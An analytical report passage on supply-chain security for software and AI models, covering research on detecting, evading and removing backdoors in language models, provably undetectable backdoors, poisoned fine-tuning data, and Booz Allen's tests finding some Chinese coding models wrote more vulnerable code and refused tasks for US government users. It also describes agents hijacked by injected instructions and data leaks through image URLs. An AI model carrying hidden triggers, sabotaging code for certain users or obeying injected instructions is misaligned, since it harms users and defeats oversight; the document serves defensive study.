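The test in the first row covers only the leakage idea from Microsoft's scanner, not the scoring that follows. The test in the second row checked only the first token of the model's answer, but the whale remark comes after the first sentence. Checking whole answers might work better, but it would take far more computation.

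The control models, which were also trained on questions about Musk but with neutral answers, gave ranks similar to those in the last row. An auditor can therefore use the method to learn that someone trained a model on questions about Musk, but then has to ask the model such questions and judge the replies to check for poisoning.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed a method for finding topics that trigger hidden behaviour. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give the imitator and the suspect 518 groups of test prompts and look for the groups on which the imitation is worst.

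One of the suspect models had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, although none of those prompts should have triggered the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional series also stood out. An auditor who saw both groups could probably guess the trigger.

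A backdoor that spreads to neighbouring topics is generally easier for defenders to find. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on different ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of tests. A tester who asks about politicians in general would have a good chance of finding it.

Haselhorst and colleagues may have made their test a little too easy by asking for a few prompt groups close to the triggers, although an AI model that had no information about the backdoors wrote most of the groups. All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method is also much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a random password, because there are no related topics that would reveal it.

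They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, and concluded that an attacker can't evade it without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems right at the strongest setting, where the backdoor fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. But at a milder setting it still fired on 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

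Microsoft's scanner has trouble with backdoors of this kind because it relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation, although their own method could strengthen it. Recovering a topic is hard even for someone who already knows the harmful behaviour. Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues searched inside the model for whatever produces the behaviour, which worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

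### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not close all these gaps, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions of such backdoors.

The simpler construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model for whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who sends inputs to the model will practically never see it misbehave. The XZ backdoor, which responded only to its owner's key, was protected in much the same way. The construction depends on nobody being able to forge the signatures. Someone who inspects the network, rather than only querying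 it, might notice the signature check.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves alone. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, and then trains the rest of the network honestly. Anyone who knows the direction can change an input slightly along it and flip the model's answer. For every test D that runs in a reasonable time, the theorem states that

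| Pr[D flags a backdoored model] − Pr[D flags an honest model] | is negligible

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the attacker increases the security setting. So D is no better than guessing.

The result covers two types of network, both far simpler than a language model. It assumes that the attacker carries out the training and chooses the random numbers. It also assumes that a mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, continuous learning with errors for one type of network and sparse principal component analysis for the other. Khilar cites later papers that extend undetectable backdoors to image-recognition models and some deeper networks, in one case even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

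The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can only slip poisoned documents into someone else's training data. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko that such an attacker is in a weaker position, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples and a signature check is probably too hard to learn that way. An auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct any backdoor that is easy enough to learn.

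Kaneko's argument gives some hope about models from reputable laboratories that trained on poisoned web pages. It is less reassuring about a model from an unknown Hugging Face account, because the uploader could have set the weights to anything.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor can still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), for tasks where the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, with no constant term. Then for any random r,

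f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user can avoid triggering a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. For an input x that may contain a trigger, the user picks a random value r, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input looks random on its own, so the trigger never reaches the model intact. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the process with new values of r and taking the median makes an error very unlikely.

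Nobody knows a rule like this for replies to customer complaints. For language models, researchers have to rely on further training or on removing parts of the network, and neither method provably works.

The results are mixed but better than those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. This cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. The backdoors that made answers negative became stronger when the researchers deleted 90% of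 the model, at which point its knowledge score was no better than guessing.

Someone who knows a poisoned model's trigger can still disable the wrong part of the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that detected a trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour that followed.

A company that tries one of these treatments on a downloaded model can't easily check whether it worked. The company doesn't know the trigger, so the model will probably behave the same in tests before and after treatment.

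### Screening the training data

A company that fine-tunes a model itself can also check the examples before training. The customer-service company might use old complaints and its staff's replies. Anyone can send in a complaint, so an attacker could get text into the training set. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a model during fine-tuning is also nearly constant, however large the dataset is, so a large number of genuine complaints offers little protection.

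A filter forces the attacker to supply more poisoned documents. If an attack needs 250 of them to get through and the filter catches a share r, the attacker has to supply 250 / (1 − r). That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. False alarms matter less here than with packages, because the company can leave out the flagged examples without investigating them.

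This works only if the poisoned examples look different from the others. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still teach a model to misbehave. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) reported that mixing clean examples into poisoned data can produce a backdoor in small models even when the poisoned data has little effect alone. A company that tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on it could therefore see nothing wrong and still get a backdoor when it trains on the full collection.

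## Chinese open-weight models in American products

A company that can't rule out hidden behaviour in a model has to decide how far to trust the people who trained it. Many American companies use models trained by Chinese laboratories. On 20 November 2026, the US House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China published a 50-page report on three of these companies: the rental site Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

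Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports from the committees' findings that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid online service. Uren also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Chinese models also accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading model hub, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Neither the traffic figure nor the download figure measures how much companies use a model after downloading it, because they can run it on their own machines without paying or telling its maker.

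### What the three companies run

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, according to a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

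DoorDash told the committees that its staff had tested, or at least downloaded, models by six or more Chinese developers. It was using 25 approved families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. One was embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

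Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". This business reason doesn't imply that Anysphere found anything wrong with Kimi.

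The companies have disclosed little about their security testing. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab had posted that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the models it had used before and cost less, but that comparison concerned quality and price.

DoorDash gave the fullest account of its precautions, which Uren quotes. It checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, uses several overlapping guardrails, and treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The hash check confirms that DoorDash is running the file it chose, and the format rule excludes pickle files. Neither measure detects behaviour the model learned in training. Treating proposed actions as untrusted is the most useful precaution against hidden behaviour because it limits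 the damage a model can do.

### What the committees documented and what they concluded

The facts about the three companies are fairly reliable because they come from the companies' own documents, written answers and briefings. Other parts of the report rely on weaker or less public evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models | The companies' own statements |
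| Some Chinese models write less secure code after politically sensitive prompts | Tests by outside researchers |
| Six Chinese developers copied abilities from American models on a large scale | Assessment by three US agencies |
| China spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them | The committees' interpretation of Chinese policy and subsidies |
| Ordinary evaluations may miss growing risks in Chinese models | The committees' judgement |

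The last claim matters most for screening, and the public evidence for it is thin. In April, when the inquiry had just begun, the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Uren finds the final report vague on specific risks and points out that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence, but companies can't use it for screening because they aren't allowed to read it.

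Some of the report's most alarming examples concern a different danger, that attackers will use Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairmen describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks. These are good reasons to worry about what attackers can download, but a bank that banned Chinese models from its own products would have been just as exposed to that attacker.

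The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other models, including some from model families that American companies use. These tenders are weak evidence of a backdoor, because a military wants reliable software for its own use.

The committees' two main worries, dependence and sabotage, are somewhat in tension. A developer that hopes to make foreign customers dependent on its models has a reason not to sabotage them, since one proven backdoor could drive those customers away. This incentive lowers the risk of sabotage but does not remove it, because a government might still want a backdoor to use only in a crisis.

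*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models, set a standard for recording where models come from, create an AI bill of materials and evaluate Chinese models systematically. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the recommendations would stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for such models. A federal order already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems.

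### Booz Allen's trials

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting company Booz Allen, reports the most detailed public test of how these models treat American users. The company's researchers gave coding tasks to four Chinese models and one American one in more than 2,800 trials. In one task, a model had to build an administration page for managing user accounts. The researchers sometimes added a phrase to the standing instructions, saying for example that the code was for a United States federal agency, but left the task unchanged. They then scored the code for flaws an attacker could exploit.

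They also asked the models to help US agencies with work the Chinese government would oppose. They paired many of these requests with equivalent ones about Russia. For example, they asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and for the same kind of tool to detect the Russian group Cozy Bear.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
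|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, US) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American model's. Kimi K2.5 is also the Chinese model in the best-known American coding product. Anysphere built Composer 2 on it, although Anysphere's later training may have changed how it behaves.

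The result for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to take seriously. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be chance, yet Booz Allen includes DeepSeek among the three of four Chinese models that it says wrote worse code for the US government. The main report gives no margins of error. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the researchers scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. These runs covered eight tasks, 27 descriptions of the user and two languages, so some comparisons must rest on few programs. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times.

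The appendix also says that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version of each paired request and accepted the Russian one. This contradicts DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%. The refusals themselves are still well supported, because some models cited Chinese law as the reason.

Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and recommends that the government block Chinese models, so it has an interest in the results. In its summary, it acknowledges that it found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, but it also refers to "this level of tradecraft", which suggests intent.

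Booz Allen's headline figure of 130% compares a US agency with a user who has no stated identity, so it can't show whether Qwen3-Coder responds to Americans or to government work in general. A study from October 2026 compared an American organisation with a Chinese one. According to *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026), Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for the American organisation, and an application for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. The two studies measured different things, so their figures don't contradict each other, but the 19% figure suggests that a company shouldn't assume the larger effect.

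An effect of 19% is hard for a company to detect in its own tests. Suppose a model writes a hackable program for a share p₁ of neutral users and p₂ of American ones. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many programs for each group:

n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If p₁ is 20%, a 130% increase makes p₂ 46%, and a tester needs about 50 programs per group to detect it. A 19% increase makes p₂ only 23.8%, and the tester needs about 1,850 programs per group. Booz Allen warns that many companies try each prompt only once before they approve a model, which is too few attempts to detect either increase.

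### Why the cause stays unknown

Somebody may have trained Qwen3-Coder to write worse code for Americans, but censorship training could also have that effect by accident. A model trained to avoid some subjects may produce worse work on related ones. Booz Allen recorded a possible example, in which MiniMax M2.5's reasoning included a rule against military work, but the model wrote the code anyway. The code was worse than usual and tried to import six packages that don't exist. The training data could also be the cause. If examples of government software on the web tend to be old and insecure, a model that imitates them will write insecure code when a prompt mentions a government agency.

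The American model's behaviour changed too. Claude's vulnerability score fell by 18% when the user worked for the US government, but few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had sabotaged everyone else's code. Models' output commonly varies with who is asking. A company that wants safer code from any model could try describing a more demanding customer in the prompt.

Fox News reported comparisons between the Booz Allen results and sleeper agents. The pattern is similar, but Hubinger and colleagues knew why their models misbehaved, because they had planted the backdoors themselves. Someone who sees only the behaviour has to weigh how well each explanation predicts it:

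odds of sabotage after the test = odds before × P(result if sabotaged) / P(result if not)

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has been sabotaged. If sabotage would certainly produce a result like Qwen3-Coder's, and one in five unsabotaged models would produce it by accident, the buyer should raise that estimate to about 5% after seeing the result. These numbers are invented, and a buyer who thinks such accidents are rarer would end up with a higher estimate. To learn more, researchers would need the training data and records, or would have to find the mechanism inside the model that produces the result.

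For many decisions, it doesn't matter whether the weakness is accidental or deliberate. A defence contractor has good reason to avoid Qwen3-Coder in either case, as long as other models write safer code for it. But the cause does affect how far a good test result can be trusted. Broad testing should usually find an accidental weakness, because nobody has hidden it. A saboteur would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and probably wouldn't pick one as obvious as "United States federal agency".

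### Running the model at home

Companies that use Chinese models often reply that they run them on American servers. This addresses one concern, that users' data will be sent to China. The weights are only numbers and can't open a connection to Alibaba or Moonshot themselves, and the committees accept that companies hosting the models in the United States are much less likely to send data directly to China. This reasoning doesn't apply if a company uses the developer's online service or runs code that came with the model.

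Cutting a model off from the internet doesn't prevent harm from its ordinary output. If a coding model writes a login page with a security flaw and the company puts that page online, an attacker can exploit the flaw months later, no matter where the model ran.

A customer-service model could leak data even without direct network access. If the app displays images, the model could write the address of an image on an attacker's server and include a customer's details in that address. The customer's browser would send the details to the attacker when it fetched the image. The app's developer can prevent this by displaying images only from approved addresses.

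The risk grows when the model works as an agent, with access to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. A hidden instruction in the weights could then make it send files or issue refunds. An outsider can also do this without a planted backdoor, by putting instructions into a message or web page that the agent reads. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST found that agents running on one of the company's models were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so that figure is out of date, but a company should run this kind of test on any model it gives tools to.

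The best protection is to put limits in the surrounding software, where the model can't change them. Suppose the app lets the model issue at most 200 refunds a day of up to $50 each, and a person has to approve anything beyond that. The company can then lose at most $10,000 a day through these refunds, whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking or an ordinary mistake. Such limits work equally well for American models.

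The counterargument about local servers is weakest for a coding model like Composer 2 and strongest for something like Airbnb's call summaries, provided employees read them and no software acts on them automatically.

### Origin as a guide to safety

The four Chinese models differed widely, which suggests that origin is a poor guide to the security of a model's code. One had the best score of all five models, while another showed a 130% deterioration for American government users. Booz Allen also tested only one American model, which would have had a one-in-five chance of having the lowest refusal rate even if a developer's country made no difference.

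A model's country of origin is more informative about censorship. All four Chinese models refused more of the politically sensitive tasks than Claude did, and Chinese law requires AI models to reflect official values. This matters to a human-rights group that wants help with a report on Xinjiang, but probably not to a restaurant that wants a booking page.

A developer's location also determines which government can put pressure on it. It is therefore reasonable to keep Chinese models out of weapons systems and power grids even without proof of sabotage, because the possible damage is great and other models are available. American models also carry security risks. Anyone can try to poison an American lab's training data by publishing web pages, and the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face used OpenAI's name.

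Test results also go out of date quickly. By August 2026, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a coding model that Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes as lacking guardrails. Kimi K2.5's good score in May is weak evidence about the new model's code.

### Tracing a renamed model

A rule based on a model's origin works only if the company knows where the model came from. The chairmen observe in the foreword that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Composer 2, for example, carried Anysphere's name. In November 2025, some users were already linking SWE-1.5, a coding model from the American company Cognition, to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Cognition didn't respond to the magazine's questions, and the users may be wrong.

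A hash can't settle such a question, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so gives the file a completely different hash, even if the model behaves almost the same. Someone who has both models can compare the weights directly. If w and v are the two sets of weights, each written as one long list of numbers, their similarity is

similarity = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

The weights of separately trained models usually have a cosine similarity near 0. If fine-tuning moves a model's weights by 2% of their overall length in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the original is 1 / √(1 + 0.02²), or about 0.9998, which is close to proof of common descent. Someone can try to hide the connection by reshuffling the model's internal units, as in the whale experiments. The investigator then has to match the units up again before comparing the weights.

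Cursor's customers can't make this comparison because Anysphere doesn't give them Composer 2's weights. They can only ask the model questions and look for familiar patterns in its answers. Its answers about its own origin aren't reliable, because a model can be trained to give any name.

Similar answers can also mislead about a model's origin. According to the committees, Chinese developers trained models on answers they had collected from American models through fraudulent accounts. A model trained this way may sound like an American model even though it shares none of its weights. It is also unclear whether a ban on Chinese models should cover an American model that descends from one.

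Knowing the base model is useful, but a company still has to test the version it uses, because later training can remove good behaviour as well as bad. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' report, Zhipu's newest model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and an estimated $4,400 of work reduced that to between 3% and 6%. A company that downloads a modified copy can't assume that the original safeguards are still there.

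### What records can show

Model signing is one of three kinds of record that could make it easier to trace a model's origin. It works much like package signing. The publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files. The signature on a fine-tuned model identifies whoever signed it, which may be a company that has never mentioned the base model.

A model card is a description that the developer publishes with the model. It usually covers the intended uses, the training, the test results and the known weaknesses. On Hugging Face it can also name the base model. The uploader writes the card, so its accuracy depends on the uploader's honesty.

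An AI bill of materials puts such facts into a machine-readable list, so that a buyer's software can search for, say, every product built on Qwen3-Coder. For the customer-service app's reply model, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | What the buyer learns | How the buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Which exact files the supplier used | Recompute it from the files |
| Signature | Who released the files | Verify it with the signer's public key |
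| Base model and version | Where the weights came from | Compare the weights of both models |
| Training data | What later training may have taught | Usually only by asking the supplier |
| Test results | How the model behaved in those tests | Repeat the tests |

The first three checks require the model's files, which a buyer of a hosted product doesn't receive. Customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 from an AI bill of materials for Composer 2 only if Anysphere had chosen to list it, or if a law or contract had required it to. A contract can at least penalize a false entry. The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, as Hindustan Times reports, but a company can disclose only what its own suppliers have told it.

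Coding models present a further difficulty because they don't become part of the product. If a developer at the customer-service company uses Qwen3-Coder to write the login page, the finished app contains the page but not the model, and a list of the app's components has no obvious place for it. The company could record which model helped with each change to its code. It would still need to test the login page for security flaws, as it would if a person had written every line.

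## What audits and surveys show about company practice

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere described their checks because Congress asked them to. Most companies never have to describe theirs, so outsiders learn about ordinary practice from audits of private code, studies of public code, and surveys.

### Inside 947 commercial codebases

Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 codebases that the company's auditors examined between November 2024 and October 2025. A codebase is the source code behind a product or set of products. The auditors found open-source code in 98% of the codebases. The average codebase had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier, and in a typical codebase 64% of the components were transitive dependencies.

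| The codebase contained at least one | Share of codebases |
|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | 87% |
| High-risk vulnerability | 78% |
| Critical vulnerability | 44% |
| Component four or more years out of date | 92% |
| Component with no development for two years | 93% |

These shares are high partly because a single bad component is enough to count. If each of n components independently has a probability q of containing a known vulnerability, the share of codebases with at least one is

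1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If only one component in 580 were vulnerable, about 87% of codebases with 1,180 components would still contain at least one vulnerable component. The figures for individual components are more informative. Only 7% were the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind. An old version isn't necessarily dangerous, but a company that is ten versions behind may find it difficult to install an urgent security update, because the update can break other parts of the product.

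The average number of vulnerabilities per codebase doubled in a year, from 280 to 581. Black Duck attributes this partly to AI coding assistants, but it also mentions a change in how Linux vulnerabilities are reported, which probably matters more. In 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, began to register their own vulnerabilities, and the number registered per year rose from 290 to over 3,500. Products that include Linux therefore gained hundreds of known vulnerabilities without any change to their code. The median number of vulnerabilities per codebase rose 32%, from 59 to 78, about as much as the number of components. The share of codebases with a critical vulnerability fell from 48% to 44%.

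The 947 codebases are not a random sample. Customers submit code to Black Duck for acquisitions, regulatory reasons or internal reviews, and the sample covers 197 mergers and acquisitions. Makers of business software account for 415 of the codebases. A company up for sale may have neglected maintenance or may have tidied up before the audit, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased. Black Duck also sells screening tools, and its report advertises them.

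Four old vulnerabilities in jQuery, a JavaScript library for web pages, each appeared in 25% to 28% of the audited codebases, although patches had been available for years. Any composition analysis tool should find them, so the companies either hadn't run one or hadn't acted on its results. The audit doesn't show which.

### Ten thousand malicious packages or 454,000

Counts of malicious packages are much less consistent than counts of vulnerabilities. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025. ReversingLabs (2026) reports that its detections rose 73% that year, to a little over 10,000 according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Sonatype and ReversingLabs both sell protection against such packages.

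Most of the difference seems to come from what Sonatype includes. More than half of its total (55.9%) is "repository abuse", such as packages that people publish in bulk to collect cryptocurrency rewards or advertise links. In one campaign, IndonesianFoods, someone published over 150,000 packages within a couple of days, a third of Sonatype's count for the year. ReversingLabs can't have counted those packages, or its total would be far higher.

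Another 27.5% of Sonatype's total is unwanted packages, including empty ones and demonstrations with passwords left in the code. Sonatype acknowledges that these don't necessarily harm the developer who installs them or the finished application.

The remaining categories are closer to what most people would call malware:

- Packages that send out information about the computer make up 5.7%.
- Packages that steal passwords and keys make up 3.9%.
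- Droppers, which download further malware, make up 2.7%.
- Backdoors make up 2.1%.
- Disguised code and data corruption make up the last 2.2%.

Together these come to 16.6%, or about 75,000 packages. The true number is probably lower, because the percentages appear to be shares of labels, not packages. Sonatype can give one package several labels, yet its percentages add up to 100%. A package that both steals passwords and installs a backdoor would therefore count twice.

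Even 75,000 is several times ReversingLabs' figure. The two companies may have different criteria for what is malicious, or count different things. For example, the AntV worm's 639 malicious versions of 323 packages could reasonably be counted as 639 or 323. Black Duck issued 8,899 advisories about malicious packages in the twelve months to October 2025, which is close to ReversingLabs' total.

Other counts fall in between or are higher. JFrog's 2026 report counted 171,592 malicious npm packages in 2025, according to daily.dev's *JFrog report recaps a tumultuous year in supply chain security* (2026), a total large enough that it probably includes the IndonesianFoods flood. Veracode's *Spring 2026 Threat Research* (2026) lists 33,675 packages with critical malware and 555,258 that tried to hide their code, and either could be quoted as the headline figure. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software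 Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) reports about 166,000 threats collected in total by May 2026.

Spam also distorts the trend. Sonatype's running total of malicious packages rose from 1,346,867 at the end of March 2026 (Sonatype, 2026) to 1.8 million three months later (*Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*, Sonatype, 2026). Sonatype logged about as many in that quarter as in all of 2025. The index mentions large repository-abuse campaigns during the quarter, so the risk to an ordinary company may have grown much more slowly.

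None of these counts measures harm to products. A malicious package does no damage if nobody installs it. The axios attack affected companies in many industries but would add only a few entries to any of these lists. Estimating harm would require knowing how many companies installed each package, what it could reach on their machines, and whether it got into anything they shipped.

### What SBOM generators miss

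Composition analysis is only as accurate as the SBOM it starts from. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four free SBOM generators on popular GitHub projects. For 600 projects, 200 in each of three languages, they also determined the correct list of dependencies. For Python projects, they did this by installing the dependencies in an empty environment and listing every package installed.

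The first figure in the table is the share of the real components that the tool found. The second is how many of those it listed with the correct version.

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57%, 22% | 38%, 54% | 87%, 90% |
| Microsoft | 66%, 70% | 98%, 96% | 80%, 89% |
| Trivy | 32%, 27% | 55%, 82% | 27%, 67% |
| Syft | 34%, 31% | 37%, 74% | 40%, 69% |

A vulnerability usually affects only certain versions of a component, so a tool can match it reliably only if the component is listed with the right version number. Multiplying the share of components listed by the share of those with the right version gives a rough estimate of how often that happens. By this estimate, Microsoft's tool lists about 46% of Python components and 94% of Java components with the right version, and GitHub's tool about 12% of Python components.

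The poor Python results are only partly due to the tools. GitHub's tool left 9,575 Python components without a version, and in 62% of these cases the project's own requirements file gave none. The correct version then depends on the day of installation, so a tool can't determine it from the source code. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) likewise reports that 74.4% of detected dependencies declared no explicit version. A company can avoid much of this problem by using lock files or by generating the component list from the environment it ships.

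Trivy found only 27% of the components in the JavaScript projects, even though every project had a lock file. This may be because some generators leave out packages needed only during development. Leaving them out makes sense for a list of what customers receive, but a company checking whether its developers installed a credential stealer needs those packages on the list too.

In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 small test programs in six languages, so they knew exactly which components each one contained. They then ran five generators on these programs. The generators mostly detected components installed by a package manager, helped by lock files that the researchers supplied. None detected a source file copied from another project, and they missed nearly all components added while a program was being built or running.

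Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry study that classed 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 as copy-pasted. Black Duck's auditors found 16% of open-source components only by matching fragments of code, examining compiled files or checking by hand. A scan of the package lists would miss these components, which number about 190 in an average codebase.

Part of the problem is that "component" has no agreed definition. According to Reichmann and colleagues, a system library counts as a component under the US executive order on cybersecurity but not under the definition of the NTIA, the US agency that set the first minimum requirements for SBOMs.

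Tools also give the same component different names. In the same study, one Java package appeared as `java-dependency-one` in one SBOM and as `io.github.sbenchmark:java-dependency-one` in another. A program that compares the text may not recognize these as the same package. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, a misidentified component can hide a real vulnerability or cause a false alert. Attackers might also cause such errors deliberately. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a possible attack that makes software misread a project's files and so changes the SBOM's contents.

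Checks based on a company's software bill of materials (SBOM) miss any component the SBOM omits. Nobody gets an alert when a researcher discovers a vulnerability in that component, and nobody reviews its licence. If the component turns out to be malicious, a search of the SBOM will wrongly suggest that the company never used it. Even with a correct SBOM, a company needs good vulnerability data. Sonatype examined 1,718 open-source vulnerabilities from 2025 and found that 65% had no severity score in the main US database, so a company that acts only on high scores could overlook a serious one.

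A waiting period or a malware detector doesn't need an SBOM if it applies to each package at download. But these checks don't cover code that a developer pastes in from a web page. To find that code, a company needs the slower matching of code fragments that Black Duck's auditors use.

### Before adopting a package

Surveys give some idea of what companies do before adding a package to a product, but most of this evidence is self-reported. In Black Duck's survey, fewer than half of organisations rated themselves as highly effective at tracking and managing open-source dependencies. 65% reported a supply-chain attack in the past year, although respondents may define an attack differently.

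The same company's research found that 71% of companies that forbid AI coding assistants admit that their developers use them anyway. This affects screening because an assistant that writes code often chooses packages as well. Developers could also ignore a rule that they install only approved packages, unless something enforces it.

Companies usually enforce such a rule with an internal mirror, their own package server between developers and the public registries. The mirror can refuse packages that are unapproved or too new. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main Java registry, and can see from download traffic that many build machines don't use a mirror. They repeatedly fetch the same files from the public registry, whereas a working mirror would normally fetch each file once.

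Sonatype found that Gradle, a popular Java build tool, re-downloads files about four times as often as its rival Maven. It explains that a company can't easily impose one mirror on all its Gradle projects, so many builds bypass the mirror by accident. A security manager could therefore report in good faith that the company uses a mirror, even though some of its products are built without it.

The traffic doesn't show what share of companies have mirrors, because a badly configured build makes thousands of requests and a well-run mirror makes very few. Sonatype also has a financial interest, since it pays for the traffic and sells mirror software. A mirror that only stores copies to save time offers little protection, because it stores malicious releases as well as good ones.

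Public evidence on malware checks consists mainly of single cases, such as the waiting period that OpenAI has partly introduced and the 37-day trial of a detector at a company. Neither case shows how common such checks are.

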